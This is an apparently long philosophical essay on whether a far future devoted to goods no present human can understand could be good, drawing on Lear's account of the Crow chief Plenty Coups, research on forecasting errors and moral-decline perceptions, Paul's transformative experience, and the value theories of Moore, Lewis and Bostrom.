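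The answer depends on how Crow life worked, which the philosopher Charles Taylor explains in a 2007 review of the book for The New York Review of Books. A people that follows the buffalo has no fixed territory, so it has to make its rivals recognise a boundary that keeps moving. A Crow warrior would plant a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and then had to hold that ground or die. This was a way of "counting coups", and those who had counted the most received the highest honour. Nearly everything else in Crow life referred to war. Children's names came from a famous man's exploits, women danced wearing scalps, and the Sun Dance was a prayer for revenge.

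The Crow moved to a reservation near the end of the nineteenth century, and buffalo hunting and intertribal war ended. Lear compares two ways it could become impossible to order a buffalo burger. In one, the waiter says the last buffalo is dead. In the other, restaurants no longer exist, so nothing anyone says could count as ordering. Counting coups became impossible in this second, deeper way. A man on the reservation could still push a stick into the ground, but he would not be marking a boundary against anyone.

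Larger ideas lost their meaning too, because nobody knew any longer what it took to be brave or to be a chief. One Crow woman said she was trying to live a life she did not understand. Taylor contrasts this with a violinist whose world of concerts disappears. The violinist suffers a terrible loss but can still be a wife, earn money or join a political movement. A Crow warrior had no such separate roles, since even being a father meant passing on a warrior's skills.

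Visions that Plenty Coups sought as a boy had prepared him for this. He was 11, according to The Christian Century's *What does it mean to hope?*, when he fasted alone in a remote place and cut off a fingertip. He saw buffalo cover the land and suddenly vanish, and creatures like cows take their place. He saw himself as an old man, and he saw a great wind blow down a forest and leave only the tree where the chickadee lived. In Crow tradition, this small, weak bird listens to others and learns from their successes and failures. The dream implied that the old life would end and that the Crow could survive if they imitated the chickadee, but it didn't show what kind of life they would have.

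We ordinarily hope for things whose goodness we understand but which we may not get. Lear calls the hope of Plenty Coups radical because its object was "a future goodness that transcends the current ability to understand what it is". The paper *Adorno on Hope* concludes from this that people can recognise such a good only in retrospect, once the new life has given them the concepts to describe it.

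Lear later saw this happen. Nina Sanders, a Crow curator, spent a year struggling over how an exhibition at Chicago's Field Museum should present Crow women and warriors. At the celebration, a tribal leader told her she had counted coups that day. In the interview for the University of Notre Dame, Lear says Plenty Coups could never have imagined this as counting coups, but it would have been clear to him if he had lived to see it. The good he could not conceive of was therefore comprehensible after growth, like most of the goods that baffled the merchant.

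### Whether radical hope is reasonable

Lear argues that human beings are finite and that the world contains more good than we can grasp. If so, a people may still have a chance of a good life after losing every concept it has used to describe one. Plenty Coups also believed that God protected the Crow, but Lear thinks that radical hope doesn't require religious belief. Taylor is less sure that anyone could sustain it without faith in something, whether God, history or human resilience.

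To separate hope from wishful thinking, Lear looks at how Plenty Coups behaved, because the possibility of an unknown good is not enough to tell them apart. The dream he relied on predicted a disaster instead of denying one. He allied the Crow with the United States against the Sioux, Cheyenne and Arapaho because he thought nothing else would save their land, but he never fully trusted the government. He told young Crow to study so that white people could not use their knowledge to oppress them. He also led delegations to Washington, which helped the tribe keep large territories.

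Lear counts all this as courage in Aristotle's sense, a middle course between being too afraid to look at the facts and making a satisfying but useless last stand. Without hope, the Crow would have stopped looking for a new way to live. The hope was only that if they listened to others and learned from them in the right way, something good would come of it.

This is a good case against the practical reading of the comprehensibility requirement, because Plenty Coups had reason to work for a future whose goods he couldn't yet understand. But the old Crow life was ending anyway, so he wasn't giving up a familiar good he could have kept. Hoping for an unknown good may be sensible once the known ones have gone, even if trading Bach for X may be foolish when we could have kept Bach. Much of what Plenty Coups wanted was also easy to understand, since he wanted the Crow to survive together on their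 own land.

Critics of the book have asked how much the Crow really lost. Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, complains that Lear confuses a way of life becoming impossible with its becoming unintelligible. The old life is impossible for someone whose beloved has died but who still longs for it, and unintelligible to someone who has fallen out of love and can no longer understand the attraction. Dreyfus thinks both of Lear's restaurant cases show only impossibility, since a person could feel nostalgic for restaurants. The old life would be unintelligible to a buffalo-burger lover who had become a crusading vegetarian and could not imagine why anyone would order one. Dreyfus asks whether Plenty Coups, when he buried his coup-stick at the grave of the Unknown Soldier, thought heroic fighting was no longer possible or had stopped seeing why anyone would do it.

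Lear replies in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that cultural collapse threatens practical intelligibility, and that people overlook this when they treat the problem as one for theoretical reason. An old warrior might still explain exactly what counting coups had been, yet be unable to use the idea in deciding what to do the next morning. This seems a fair answer about the Crow, but Dreyfus's distinction also matters for X. Descendants who still loved Bach but preferred X could compare the two. If they could no longer see why anyone ever listened to Bach, we would learn less from their preference for X.

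Chokr, in a review also titled *Radical Hope*, doubts that later events vindicated Plenty Coups. The Sioux chief Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government, and Chokr asks how far the descendants of the Crow are still Crow in their beliefs, values and practices. The Crow may have survived only by ceasing to be Crow. Lear's story about Nina Sanders is a partial answer, because it was a Crow leader who applied the old concept to her. But the concept had changed a great deal, and someone who shared Sitting Bull's view could say that a museum exhibition has little in common with a warrior's stand except the name.

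Plenty Coups's hope also relied on a connection with the past. *Adorno on Hope* compares Lear's account with that of the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who thought the Holocaust had cast doubt on the value of the past itself. Adorno denied that we can even imagine a good world, since our imagination is a product of the bad one. Plenty Coups never had to doubt that Crow life had been good, and he hoped it would revive in a form he couldn't foresee. X continues nothing we could recognise, so his example helps its defenders less than it first appears to.

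This is also a single case, and we know about it partly because it went comparatively well. According to Taylor, destroying a people's way of life more commonly leads to demoralisation, addiction and violence at home. Many people in those communities may also have hoped for something they couldn't describe, and we would have to count them too to estimate how often radical hope comes true.

### From past moral change to future moral change

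The merchant and the Crow suggest a general argument.

1. Thoughtful people in the past failed to see the good in some things that really are good, and condemned others as evil.
2. They failed for ordinary reasons, such as limited experience and trust in the teachings around them.
3. The same causes affect us.
4. So we are probably failing to see the good in some things that later people will rightly value.

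This argument is inductive and, unlike the comparison with animals, doesn't require that there be beings more intelligent than us. If it works, it gives us some reason not to rely on our first reaction to a future that looks empty or wrong.

One objection is that we grade the past by our own standards, so we are bound to find progress. Someone who wanders across a plain at random will usually find, when he stops, that his recent positions were nearer to him than his early ones, and it may seem to him that he was heading there all along. Similarly, if moral views had drifted at random since 1500, people today would still tend to think that history had been moving towards the truth. Experiments on how people judge moral change might show how strong this tendency is, but not whether the change was an improvement.

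The objection is weakest where the past and the present share a standard. The merchant wants his children to live, so he would count the end of smallpox as an improvement by his own standards. Toleration can also be defended in part by past standards, since Europeans fought long religious wars after 1500 and the survivors had their own reasons to want peace. The objection is much stronger for abstract art and same-sex marriage, where we can't defend our view without appealing to standards that the merchant rejects. Judging by present-day standards doesn't commit us to finding progress everywhere, since many people today think by those standards that factory farms are worse than anything farmers did to animals in 1500.

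Another objection is that many earlier people would have rejected the outcome, and their view may count. If we give the merchant's opinions some weight, a change that horrifies him is less obviously progress. Part of his horror rests on a prediction that God will strike a city that permits same-sex marriage, and he might reconsider after visiting Amsterdam, where such marriages have been legal since 2001. But he might also believe that God forbids them whatever the consequences. We reject that belief because we think it is mistaken, not because it is old. Likewise, our objections to X should not lose force merely because our descendants will regard us as ancient.

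The historical argument gives us more reason to be humble about activities whose point escapes us than about harms we already understand. If our descendants revived slavery and thought it good, the induction, applied without limit, would imply that we should doubt our disapproval, as the merchant should have doubted his. Few people would accept that, and they don't have to, because we know what slavery does to the enslaved, and no later change of opinion would alter it. Someone who trusts a process of reflection more than any one generation's verdict would also want to know how our descendants came to change their minds.

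The length of time is a further difficulty. If we assume that moral views improved in each of the last five centuries, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for runs of successes gives a probability of 6/7, or about 86 per cent, that they will improve again in the next century, but only 6/10,006, or about 0.06 per cent, that they will improve in every one of the next 10,000. Progress doesn't require an unbroken run, since it could survive some bad centuries. But the rule also assumes that each century has the same independent chance of improvement, which is hard to believe over a million years.

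Everyone in the historical sample had a human brain, and most changes cited as moral progress concern how humans treat each other. Future beings might have minds unlike ours, or live so long that new generations' values never replace the old ones. Past progress could be followed by more progress, stagnation or decline. It provides fair evidence that some of our views will look foolish in 2500, but very little evidence about the value of X.

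### Future people looking back

The merchant finds much of our world baffling, but we understand him fairly well. We can read his letters, and we can follow Aquinas's argument about forgers even though we reject it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this one-way understanding in an essay that imagines our distant descendants looking back at the twenty-first century, after spreading across many galaxies and doing profoundly good things for billions of years. As they trace their history backwards, their civilisation gets smaller until it occupies a single planet, where a few billion people could have ended it.

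Carlsmith doesn't claim to know what our far-future descendants value. He cites an estimate that about 10<sup>16</sup> humans might live on Earth if it stayed habitable for hundreds of millions of years, but he treats such counts as a gesture towards a kind of good that we are in a very poor position to understand. He says only that their lives are filled with something somewhat akin to friendships, discoveries, dances and bonfires. He expects that if they are much wiser than we are, they will be able to do something better than any particular future we now imagine and dislike. That may be so, but it assumes that they will be wiser, and whether they will be is part of what someone worried about such a future wants to know.

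Carlsmith's examples of understanding across time come from old books. Almost 2,000 years ago, Seneca wrote that long research would reveal things then hidden, and that a single lifetime would not be enough to study the heavens. Carlsmith feels like telling Seneca that he got the basic picture right. Walt Whitman told readers a century or more after him that people would still be watching the sunset and the tides as they crossed to Brooklyn. Carlsmith calls the feeling he gets from such passages "shared reality", and he hopes that our descendants might feel something similar about us.

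Seneca correctly predicted that there would be discoveries, but he didn't know about galaxies or radio waves. We might be right in the same general way if we said that the future will contain goods we can't name, although we remember Seneca's prediction partly because it came true. Whitman succeeded differently, by choosing things that have hardly changed since. A person on the river can still see the sunset he described. If the practitioners of X had kept nothing from our time, they could still understand every word of Whitman without sharing any of it, as a historian understands a dead religion.

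Carlsmith calls his picture a mixture of thought experiment and fantasy, not a forecast or an argument. Future people might not think in our terms, and if things go badly they may find our hopes naive or sad. Even if they understood us, they might not have continued anything we care about. We understand why Florence hanged Savonarola, for example, but we are glad that cities no longer do such things.

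## What people can judge about lives they have not lived

We have to judge our distant descendants' lives in advance, and nobody can check our verdict. People also judge lives much closer to their present one, such as the one they will lead in ten years or the life of someone who uses a wheelchair. Psychologists can compare those judgements with what happens later or what people living such lives report.

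### Expecting to stay the same

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked whether people foresee how much they will change. They recruited most of their 19,000 participants through the website of a French television show. In the first study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 completed a short personality questionnaire. Some then completed it again as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of those ten years older, for example 18-year-olds' predictions with 28-year-olds' memories. Across the whole age range, people expected less change than those a decade older remembered.

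A second study asked 2,717 people how important they found ten values, such as hedonism, success and security. It found the same pattern, which weakened with age but persisted among people over 50. A third study, of 7,130 people, found it for favourite music, food, hobbies and best friends. In an experiment with 170 people, one group would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while the other would pay $80 to see the band they had loved ten years earlier play in the coming week.

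The older group might have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check this, Quoidbach and colleagues used data on 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about a decade apart. They measured agreement between sets of scores with a statistic that equals 1 when the two sets agree perfectly. It was 0.52 for the Americans' two tests, 0.51 for present and remembered scores, and 0.65 for present and predicted scores. So people seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the Americans used a different questionnaire and answered it on two occasions. People answer a little inconsistently from one year to the next, and are less likely to do so when they rate their present and future selves in one sitting.

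Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, raises a different objection, that people may predict their present score even when they expect to change. If a woman thinks she is equally likely to become one point more outgoing or one point less, her best single guess is her present score, even though she is sure she will change. The researchers had partly anticipated this by asking another 1,163 people how much they would change "as a person", without asking in which direction. Those people also expected less change than older people reported. Jarrett accepts that this helps but points out that nobody did the same for values. He also thinks the concert comparison is unfair, because people know what their old favourites went on to record.

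The illusion may not extend to life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019) used three waves of data on 2,390 American adults and concluded that most had either predicted their later satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson drew the opposite conclusion from the same data in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020). They argued that an average can stay the same while individuals change a great deal, just as the average height of the lifts in a skyscraper hardly changes while each lift goes up and down. Harris and Busseri stood by their result in a reply.

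People do foresee some changes. Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022), in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, found that students expected to become calmer and more dependable over the next ten years, which is how people usually change. But people generally underestimate change, in others as well as in themselves. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants thought personality changed less than almost anything else on the list. Data from 166,971 people followed over time in four countries showed that it changed as much as income, health or self-esteem, and often more.

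This evidence bears on goods that are comprehensible after growth. If people underestimate how much their values will change in ten years, they probably also underestimate what they could come to value in a life of 170 years. But participants in the values study could only give more or less weight to ten values already on the questionnaire, so they could not have recorded an entirely new one. The study therefore measured only shifts among familiar goods, which do not include X.

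### Disability from outside and from inside

Some of the largest errors psychologists have found in affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own feelings, concern disability. Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury*, asked 233 emergency doctors, nurses and technicians to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 per cent thought they would be glad to be alive, compared with 92 per cent of people with such injuries who said they were. The emergency staff usually saw patients in the first hours after injury and rarely met them at home five years later.

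People with an illness might say they are happier than they are when a researcher asks about their lives as a whole. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to avoid this by asking about mood at particular moments. For a week, 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people of similar backgrounds carried handheld computers that prompted them at random times to record how they felt. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy group. The healthy people had expected dialysis to make them much more miserable.

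People who imagine becoming paralysed tend to picture the accident and the things they could no longer do, rather than an ordinary day years later, when they would be thinking about work or dinner. They also forget how quickly they have got used to things before. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005), in *Disability and Sunshine*, found that people estimated the quality of life with paraplegia as higher after recalling how their feelings about a past event had faded. Asking people to think about a wider range of daily activities did not raise their estimates.

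But adaptation has limits. Richard Lucas (2007) used national surveys that had followed 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain from before they became disabled until years afterwards. Their satisfaction with life fell by a moderate to large amount, and most of the loss lasted. Other critics have questioned how psychologists measure forecasting errors of all kinds. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, pointed out that a person is thinking about an election when she predicts how she will feel if her candidate loses, but may not be when a researcher later asks how happy she is in general. Part of the apparent error may come from this change of question, although Wilson and Gilbert replied that the error remains when the questions match.

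These criticisms narrow the gap, but they don't close it for spinal injuries. People can lose a good deal of happiness after an injury and still be very glad to be alive. Outsiders go wrong mainly by treating a loss as if it filled a person's whole life. We could easily make the same mistake about the far future. If we learned that our descendants had no families, for example, we might picture a lonely human being and forget that they would have many other things to think about.

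It is harder to say whose rating we should trust. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) compared people living with a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, with people who had since had theirs reversed. Former patients would give up much more of their remaining life to avoid a colostomy than current patients would, and about as much as members of the public who had never had one. The former patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, so they look like the competent judges Mill wanted, yet they disagreed with people still living with one. Either the former patients had forgotten what it was like, or the current patients had lowered their standards.

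The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that outsiders are too quick to choose the second explanation. If we can dismiss disabled people who say they value their lives because they have merely adjusted, we can dismiss almost anyone whose way of life we find unattractive. Her argument gives us some reason not to explain away the devotion of X's practitioners. The reason is weaker than it is for disabled people, who can tell us in detail what they value, much of which we value too.

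### Why people think morality is declining

People also misjudge whole societies. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 survey questions, put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019, about whether other people's morality had changed. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said it had got worse. The proportion who said so hardly varied over those 70 years. The pattern was much the same for 58 such questions put to 354,120 people in 59 other countries.

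If morality had declined steadily since 1949, people should have described those around them more negatively over time. Mastroianni and Gilbert tested this with 107 questions about the present, such as whether other people had treated the respondent with respect all of the previous day. Pollsters had asked more than four million Americans these questions between 1965 and 2020, repeating each one after at least ten years. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in the answers.

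In another study, 387 Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.27 for the present, 4.96 for the year the participant turned 20, 5.13 for the year they were born and 5.14 for 20 years before that. So participants thought the decline had begun around the time they were born. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) describes a repeat of this study with 533 people that found the same pattern.

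Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two habits of mind together produce the illusion. People notice bad news about strangers more than good news, which makes the present look grim, and bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. This would explain why the participants saw no decline before they were born, since they had no memories of that time, and why they thought the people they knew personally had improved.

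The evidence that morality has stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that people think it has declined. Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* points out that most of the survey questions about the present cover only the years from about 2000 to 2015. In one of the few older series, the share of Americans who find others trustworthy falls from about 45 to 30 per cent over some 50 years, which Mastroianni and Gilbert count as a negligible change. The post suggests that their statistic hides large shifts, and the arithmetic supports this. If the fall follows a straight line, the year explains only about 0.8 per cent of the variation in answers, because people interviewed in the same year disagree so much.

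Astral Codex Ten offers another explanation of the decline people perceive, which is that they judge later generations by the standards they grew up with. Someone born in 1940 learned that morality meant going to church, working hard and staying chaste before marriage. By those standards the United States really did decline, partly because later generations were no longer trying to meet them. Standards do shift in this way. *Global directions of change in moral norms* describes a comparison of opinion on 27 moral issues in the United States and Britain. Over half a century, opinion had changed in almost identical ways in both countries, including a fast rise in acceptance of homosexuality.

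If the illusion comes from faded memories and bad news, we can learn little from it about X, because we have neither memories nor news of X's practitioners. But if it comes from each generation judging the next by the standards it grew up with, then almost any society whose standards have changed will look worse to us than it does to its own members. After a million years of such change, we should expect a society to look decayed to us whether or not it is.

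### Judging a future from a description

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. They were then asked whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes than between the second and third. Someone who cares mostly about the deaths will say yes, because the first difference involves far more of them, while someone who cares mostly about losing the whole future will say no and regard extinction as uniquely bad.

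Some participants read only the three outcomes. Others also read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived. A third group read a description of that future as "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage of each group who judged extinction uniquely bad, counting only participants who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

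| Participants | Outcomes only | Reminded of a long future | Told the future would be very good |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23 | 50 | 77 |
| US public | 19 | 39 | 67 |
| Oxford students | 37 | not asked | 77 |
| People devoted to reducing extinction risk | 86 | not asked | 95 |

Most people care about a distant future when they are told it will be wonderful. But the researchers told the participants this, so they did not have to judge it for themselves. The details were also easy to approve of, since almost everyone already dislikes war and depression.

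A more recent survey, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), found that 69 per cent of an American sample and 70 per cent of a Chinese sample thought human extinction within a century would be bad, while 7 and 9 per cent thought it would be good. One of the reasons participants endorsed most strongly was that extinction would destroy all human progress. We can't tell whether they would think a civilisation devoted to X had continued that progress.

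Researchers could test whether ordinary people accept the comprehensibility requirement by describing two futures whose inhabitants are equally happy, free and sure that their lives are worthwhile. In one, the inhabitants spend their time on music and friendship, and in the other on something that no present human could follow. If participants preferred the first, that would suggest that they care about understanding a future as well as about how well it goes for its inhabitants, though it would not show whether they were right to care.

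### Becoming a vampire

Psychologists can measure these errors because the lives they study are close to ours. A paralysed man can tell a researcher how he feels, and the researcher knows what his words mean. People overestimate the misery of many misfortunes and the joy of many successes, so we can't apply one general correction to X. We might be too gloomy or too hopeful about it, depending on whether it sounded like a loss or like heaven.

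The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that in some cases the problem is more fundamental than bias. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. It would be painless, and you would not have to hurt anyone. You would gain great strength, new senses and immortality, but you could never change back. Your friends have all done it and say they love it, but they tell you that you can't understand what it is like while you are still human.

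On the usual theory of rational choice, you should judge how good each possible outcome of your decision would be for you and weight it by its probability. Paul thinks you can't do this when deciding whether to become a vampire, for two reasons. First, you can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one. The same is true of tasting an unfamiliar fruit, but that leaves you much the same person. Second, becoming a vampire would change what you care about. You might find drinking blood disgusting now and like nothing better later, and it isn't obvious which preference should guide your choice. Paul calls experiences that change both your knowledge and your preferences in this way transformative. Her main real example is having a first child.

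One reply is that people can rely on testimony. Elizabeth Harman argues that a woman who has never had a child can learn from other people that having one would be good for her, even if she can't imagine how it would feel. Richard Pettigrew adds that standard decision theory can be applied despite this kind of ignorance. Suppose your present life rates 50 out of 100, and that among people like you who became vampires, 70 per cent ended up at 80 and the rest at 10. The expected value of becoming a vampire is then 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10, or 59, which is higher than 50, so you should become one even though you have no idea what it is like.

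The calculation works only if the vampires' ratings mean the same as yours. If the bite made everyone praise vampire life, whatever it was like, your vampire friends would be just as enthusiastic. Even honest vampires might misremember being human. Prati and Senik (2022) examined about 260,000 ratings of life satisfaction from more than 60,000 people and found that those who were happy when asked remembered their lives as having improved more than they had. Harman warns elsewhere against choosing something just because you will be glad of it later. Parents who turn down a treatment for their baby's deafness may be glad afterwards, because they will love the child who grows up deaf, but this doesn't prove that they made the better choice.

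Paul answers that you can choose for the sake of discovery. You can't know whether you would enjoy being a vampire, but you can ask whether you want to find out what it is like and who you would become. This would give someone a reason to take up X if it were on offer today. It gives the present generation a weaker reason to bring about a future devoted to X, because we would all be dead before anybody discovered anything. We would have to value discovery by our descendants as well as our own. We also can't rely on testimony, since X's practitioners don't exist yet. Plenty Coups was in a similar position, because he could hope for a good he could not describe but could not ask anyone who had experienced it.

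### Extrapolating from the best moments

Most people who recommend a distant future still try to give some idea of what would be good about it. In *Actually possible* (2021), Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of doing so. One is to describe a concrete utopia, which has specific details and often resembles our own world with some repairs. Schubert and colleagues described a utopia of this kind to their participants, without war, crime or sadness. Critics find concrete utopias unrealistic, and Carlsmith also thinks life could become much better than these utopias suggest. George Orwell made a related complaint in 1943, when he compared inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache.

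Concrete utopias appeal to us but are probably too modest. Sublime utopias may be ambitious enough, because they stress that we could not comprehend a truly perfect future. But it is hard to care about a future if we can't say anything about it. Someone who hears that X is better than Bach in a way no human can grasp has no reason to doubt it, but no reason to get excited either.

Carlsmith suggests starting with the best moments of actual lives. Suppose a woman remembers an evening with old friends when everything seemed clearer and more alive than usual. She can compare it with an ordinary evening, notice how it was better, and imagine going further in that direction, to joy, love and understanding as far above that evening as the evening was above waiting at a bus stop. Carlsmith thinks our best experiences are nowhere near the limit of what is possible. That seems likely, since natural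 selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, not to make our best experiences as good as they could be.

This gives the sublime utopia some content without claiming to describe it. It also meets one version of the comprehensibility requirement, because we would understand the direction of improvement even if we couldn't picture the result. However, extrapolation only tells us about more of what we already have. A seven-year-old extrapolating from the best day of her life might imagine a longer birthday party with more cake, but not the satisfaction of finishing a piece of work that took ten years, though she may well feel it one day. An adult could give her a rough idea of it by reminding her of a time when she was proud of a drawing. We may have no experience that could give us even a rough idea of X.

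More of a good thing isn't always better. A bath improves as it gets warmer, but only up to a point. Some of the best moments in human lives may be good partly because they are rare or follow a long effort, and a civilisation that tried to make them permanent might lose what was good about them.

Some people do find that their best moments were a poor guide to what they could experience. Griffiths, Richards and colleagues (2006) gave psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, to 36 adults who had never taken a hallucinogen. Two months later, two thirds ranked the session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. The drug had produced these experiences within a few hours in ordinary human brains. But all the participants already took part in religious or spiritual activities, which may have influenced how they interpreted what happened.

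A feeling of great meaning can also be mistaken. The psychologist William James inhaled nitrous oxide in the 1880s and wrote down truths that seemed, while the gas lasted, to settle the deepest questions in philosophy. Once sober, he found pages of phrases about degrees of difference and differences of degree, most of which meant nothing to him. If our descendants always moved towards whatever felt most profound, they might eventually find something far better than Bach, or they might find a way to feel as James did all the time and be just as unwilling to give it up.

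## What theories of value say about goods nobody can yet understand

We need a view about what makes anything good to decide whether X's practitioners have better grounds for their devotion than William James had for his enthusiasm under nitrous oxide. The main theories of value differ on whether somebody must understand a thing for it to be good. Those that require understanding also differ on who must understand it, and it need not be us.

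### Goods that nobody can picture

G. E. Moore could allow that the best possible state of things might consist entirely of unimaginable qualities because he thought goodness does not depend on anyone's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* describes his position as non-naturalist realism, which also holds that goodness is not identical to pleasure, desire or any other property that a science could study. The far side of the moon had craters before a Soviet probe photographed them in 1959, and on Moore's view something could likewise be good even if nobody had ever thought of it. A far-future civilisation could therefore be good whether or not anyone from our time could understand it, so his theory does not entail the constitutive reading of the comprehensibility requirement.

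A drawback of Moore's view is that we couldn't recognise a good that nobody can yet understand. No instrument could detect its goodness, and his only test is to imagine the thing in isolation, which we couldn't do.

Studying the parts of X that we recognise would not help much. Suppose a visitor noticed that the practitioners were calm, attentive and kind to one another. Under Moore's principle of organic unity, we cannot find the value of X by simply adding up the value of these parts. His example, earlier in *Principia Ethica*, is the enjoyment of beauty. He thinks that a beautiful object nobody sees and bare consciousness each have little value, but that being conscious of a beautiful object is very valuable. The visitor's observations would therefore tell us little about X as a whole, since people planning a fraud may also be calm, attentive and kind to one another.

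The practitioners can understand X, so they could apply Moore's test and tell us the result. But on an attitude-independent theory, their approval is only evidence that X is good, and we would need some reason to think their judgement reliable. Their confidence would not be enough, because a paperclipper could be just as confident that paperclips pass the test.

In *The Ideal*, Moore also complains that philosophers describing heaven usually look for the single best thing and forget that two great goods together may be better than either alone. They leave out goods whose absence plainly doesn't improve the whole. We don't know whether the same complaint applies to a civilisation that spends most of its time on X and little on love or art. We can see that a heaven of solitary contemplation would be better with some friends in it because we know what contemplation and friendship are, but we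 have no idea whether more friendship would improve a life devoted to X or spoil it.

This makes it awkward to choose a future on Moore's terms. He says we have to compare the values of the results within our reach to know what we should aim at. If we had to choose between a future devoted to X and a future of friendship and art, Moore could assess only the second. He could not say that it was better than the first, but we would still choose it by his method because it would be the only candidate left.

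Other attitude-independent theories may avoid much of this difficulty. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only final good needs to know only whether X is pleasant, and the practitioners' behaviour or brain chemistry might show that. Moore's difficulty is so severe because he denies that goodness is the same as anything we could measure.

### Values we may have without knowing it

On attitude-dependent theories, something can be valuable even if nobody yet has the relevant attitude towards it. David Lewis proposes in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989) that a suitable kind of thing is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions.

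Lewis takes valuing something to be wanting to want it. A smoker who badly wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't want it does not value it. For Lewis, the ideal conditions for valuing something are those in which we imagine it as fully and accurately as possible. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, points out that this doesn't require us to know every truth, only to have a completely accurate sense of what the thing would be like.

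Lewis calls his theory subjective because it explains value through our attitudes, but he denies that whatever we think about value is true, since we may be wrong about what we would value if we knew it better. He also thinks the theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, though he admits that it comes "too close for comfort". This matters for the far future because a drug that made everybody love paperclips ought not to turn paperclips into a value.

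Bostrom uses Lewis's theory to answer the worry that anyone who hopes for posthuman goods must be abandoning human values. A disposition can exist without showing itself, as sugar is soluble even when it is dry. We may already be disposed to want to want something if we became fully acquainted with it, but never show this because we lack the senses or the intelligence that acquaintance requires. It would then be a value for us now, by our own standards, even though we could see no value in it. Bostrom concludes that we can explore posthuman ways of living without giving up our current values or favouring posthumans over humans, since some of our own ideals may be out of reach of our present biology.

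If he is right, people who reject X because they think they don't value it may be mistaken. Sobel gives an everyday version of this mistake. A man who has never tasted pineapple but would love it doesn't desire it, yet eating some would still be good for him.

Bostrom claims only that some posthuman goods may be values for us, and Lewis's theory also allows that full acquaintance with X would leave us bored or disgusted. Becoming acquainted with X might also change what we value. Wet clay flattens when dropped, but it would shatter after being fired in a kiln. We don't call wet clay fragile for that reason, because firing changes the clay rather than revealing what it was already like. If we could appreciate X only after engineers had rebuilt our minds, they might likewise have created our enthusiasm rather than revealed it.

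Bostrom's argument works best if acquaintance adds something to us without changing the rest. When a surgeon gives a deaf woman her hearing and she comes to love string quartets, we can naturally say that she was always the kind of person who would love them. That would be much less natural if the surgeon had also removed her interest in her children. Bostrom also thinks a person can gain a great deal of new capacity without ceasing to exist, as long as most of her important memories, activities and feelings remain.

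Lewis also has to say who "we" are. Suppose six people in ten would want to want X after full acquaintance, and the other four would not. If "we" means everyone, X is not a value. Bostrom states the theory for one person at a time, so on his version X would be a value for those six. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, treats this failure to converge as a recurring problem for dispositional theories. The problem becomes harder if "we" includes beings a million years from now, whose dispositions may have little in common with ours.

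Lewis's theory has one advantage over Moore's when we look for evidence. What a person would want after full acquaintance is a question about psychology, so we can sometimes predict the answer from people like her. Sobel observes that in a strange town we ask locals with similar tastes which restaurants are good. The practitioners of X could advise us in the same way if they shared enough of our tastes, and their continued enjoyment of Bach would suggest that some of them did.

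### Why better-informed desires should count

David Enoch has asked what entitles theorists who think value depends on our attitudes to appeal to ideal responses. As Sobel explains the challenge, we put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to correct. Similarly, if our desires make things good, there seems to be no correct answer that better-informed desires could get closer to.

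The challenge matters here because a theorist who accepted it might appeal instead to the desires people have now. Nobody now desires X, so X could not be good for any of us, and something close to the constitutive reading would follow.

Sobel replies that to find out which flavour of ice cream a woman likes best, we would clean her palate between tastings and vary the order of the flavours. Her responses alone determine which flavour is her favourite, but the precautions still make sense because they ensure that she is responding to the ice cream and not to a lingering taste of toothpaste. Similarly, a person who wants something under a false impression of it doesn't, in a sense, want that thing. This seems a good answer, and it applies to aversions too. Someone who recoils from X because she pictures rows of people staring at a wall is reacting to that picture rather than to X.

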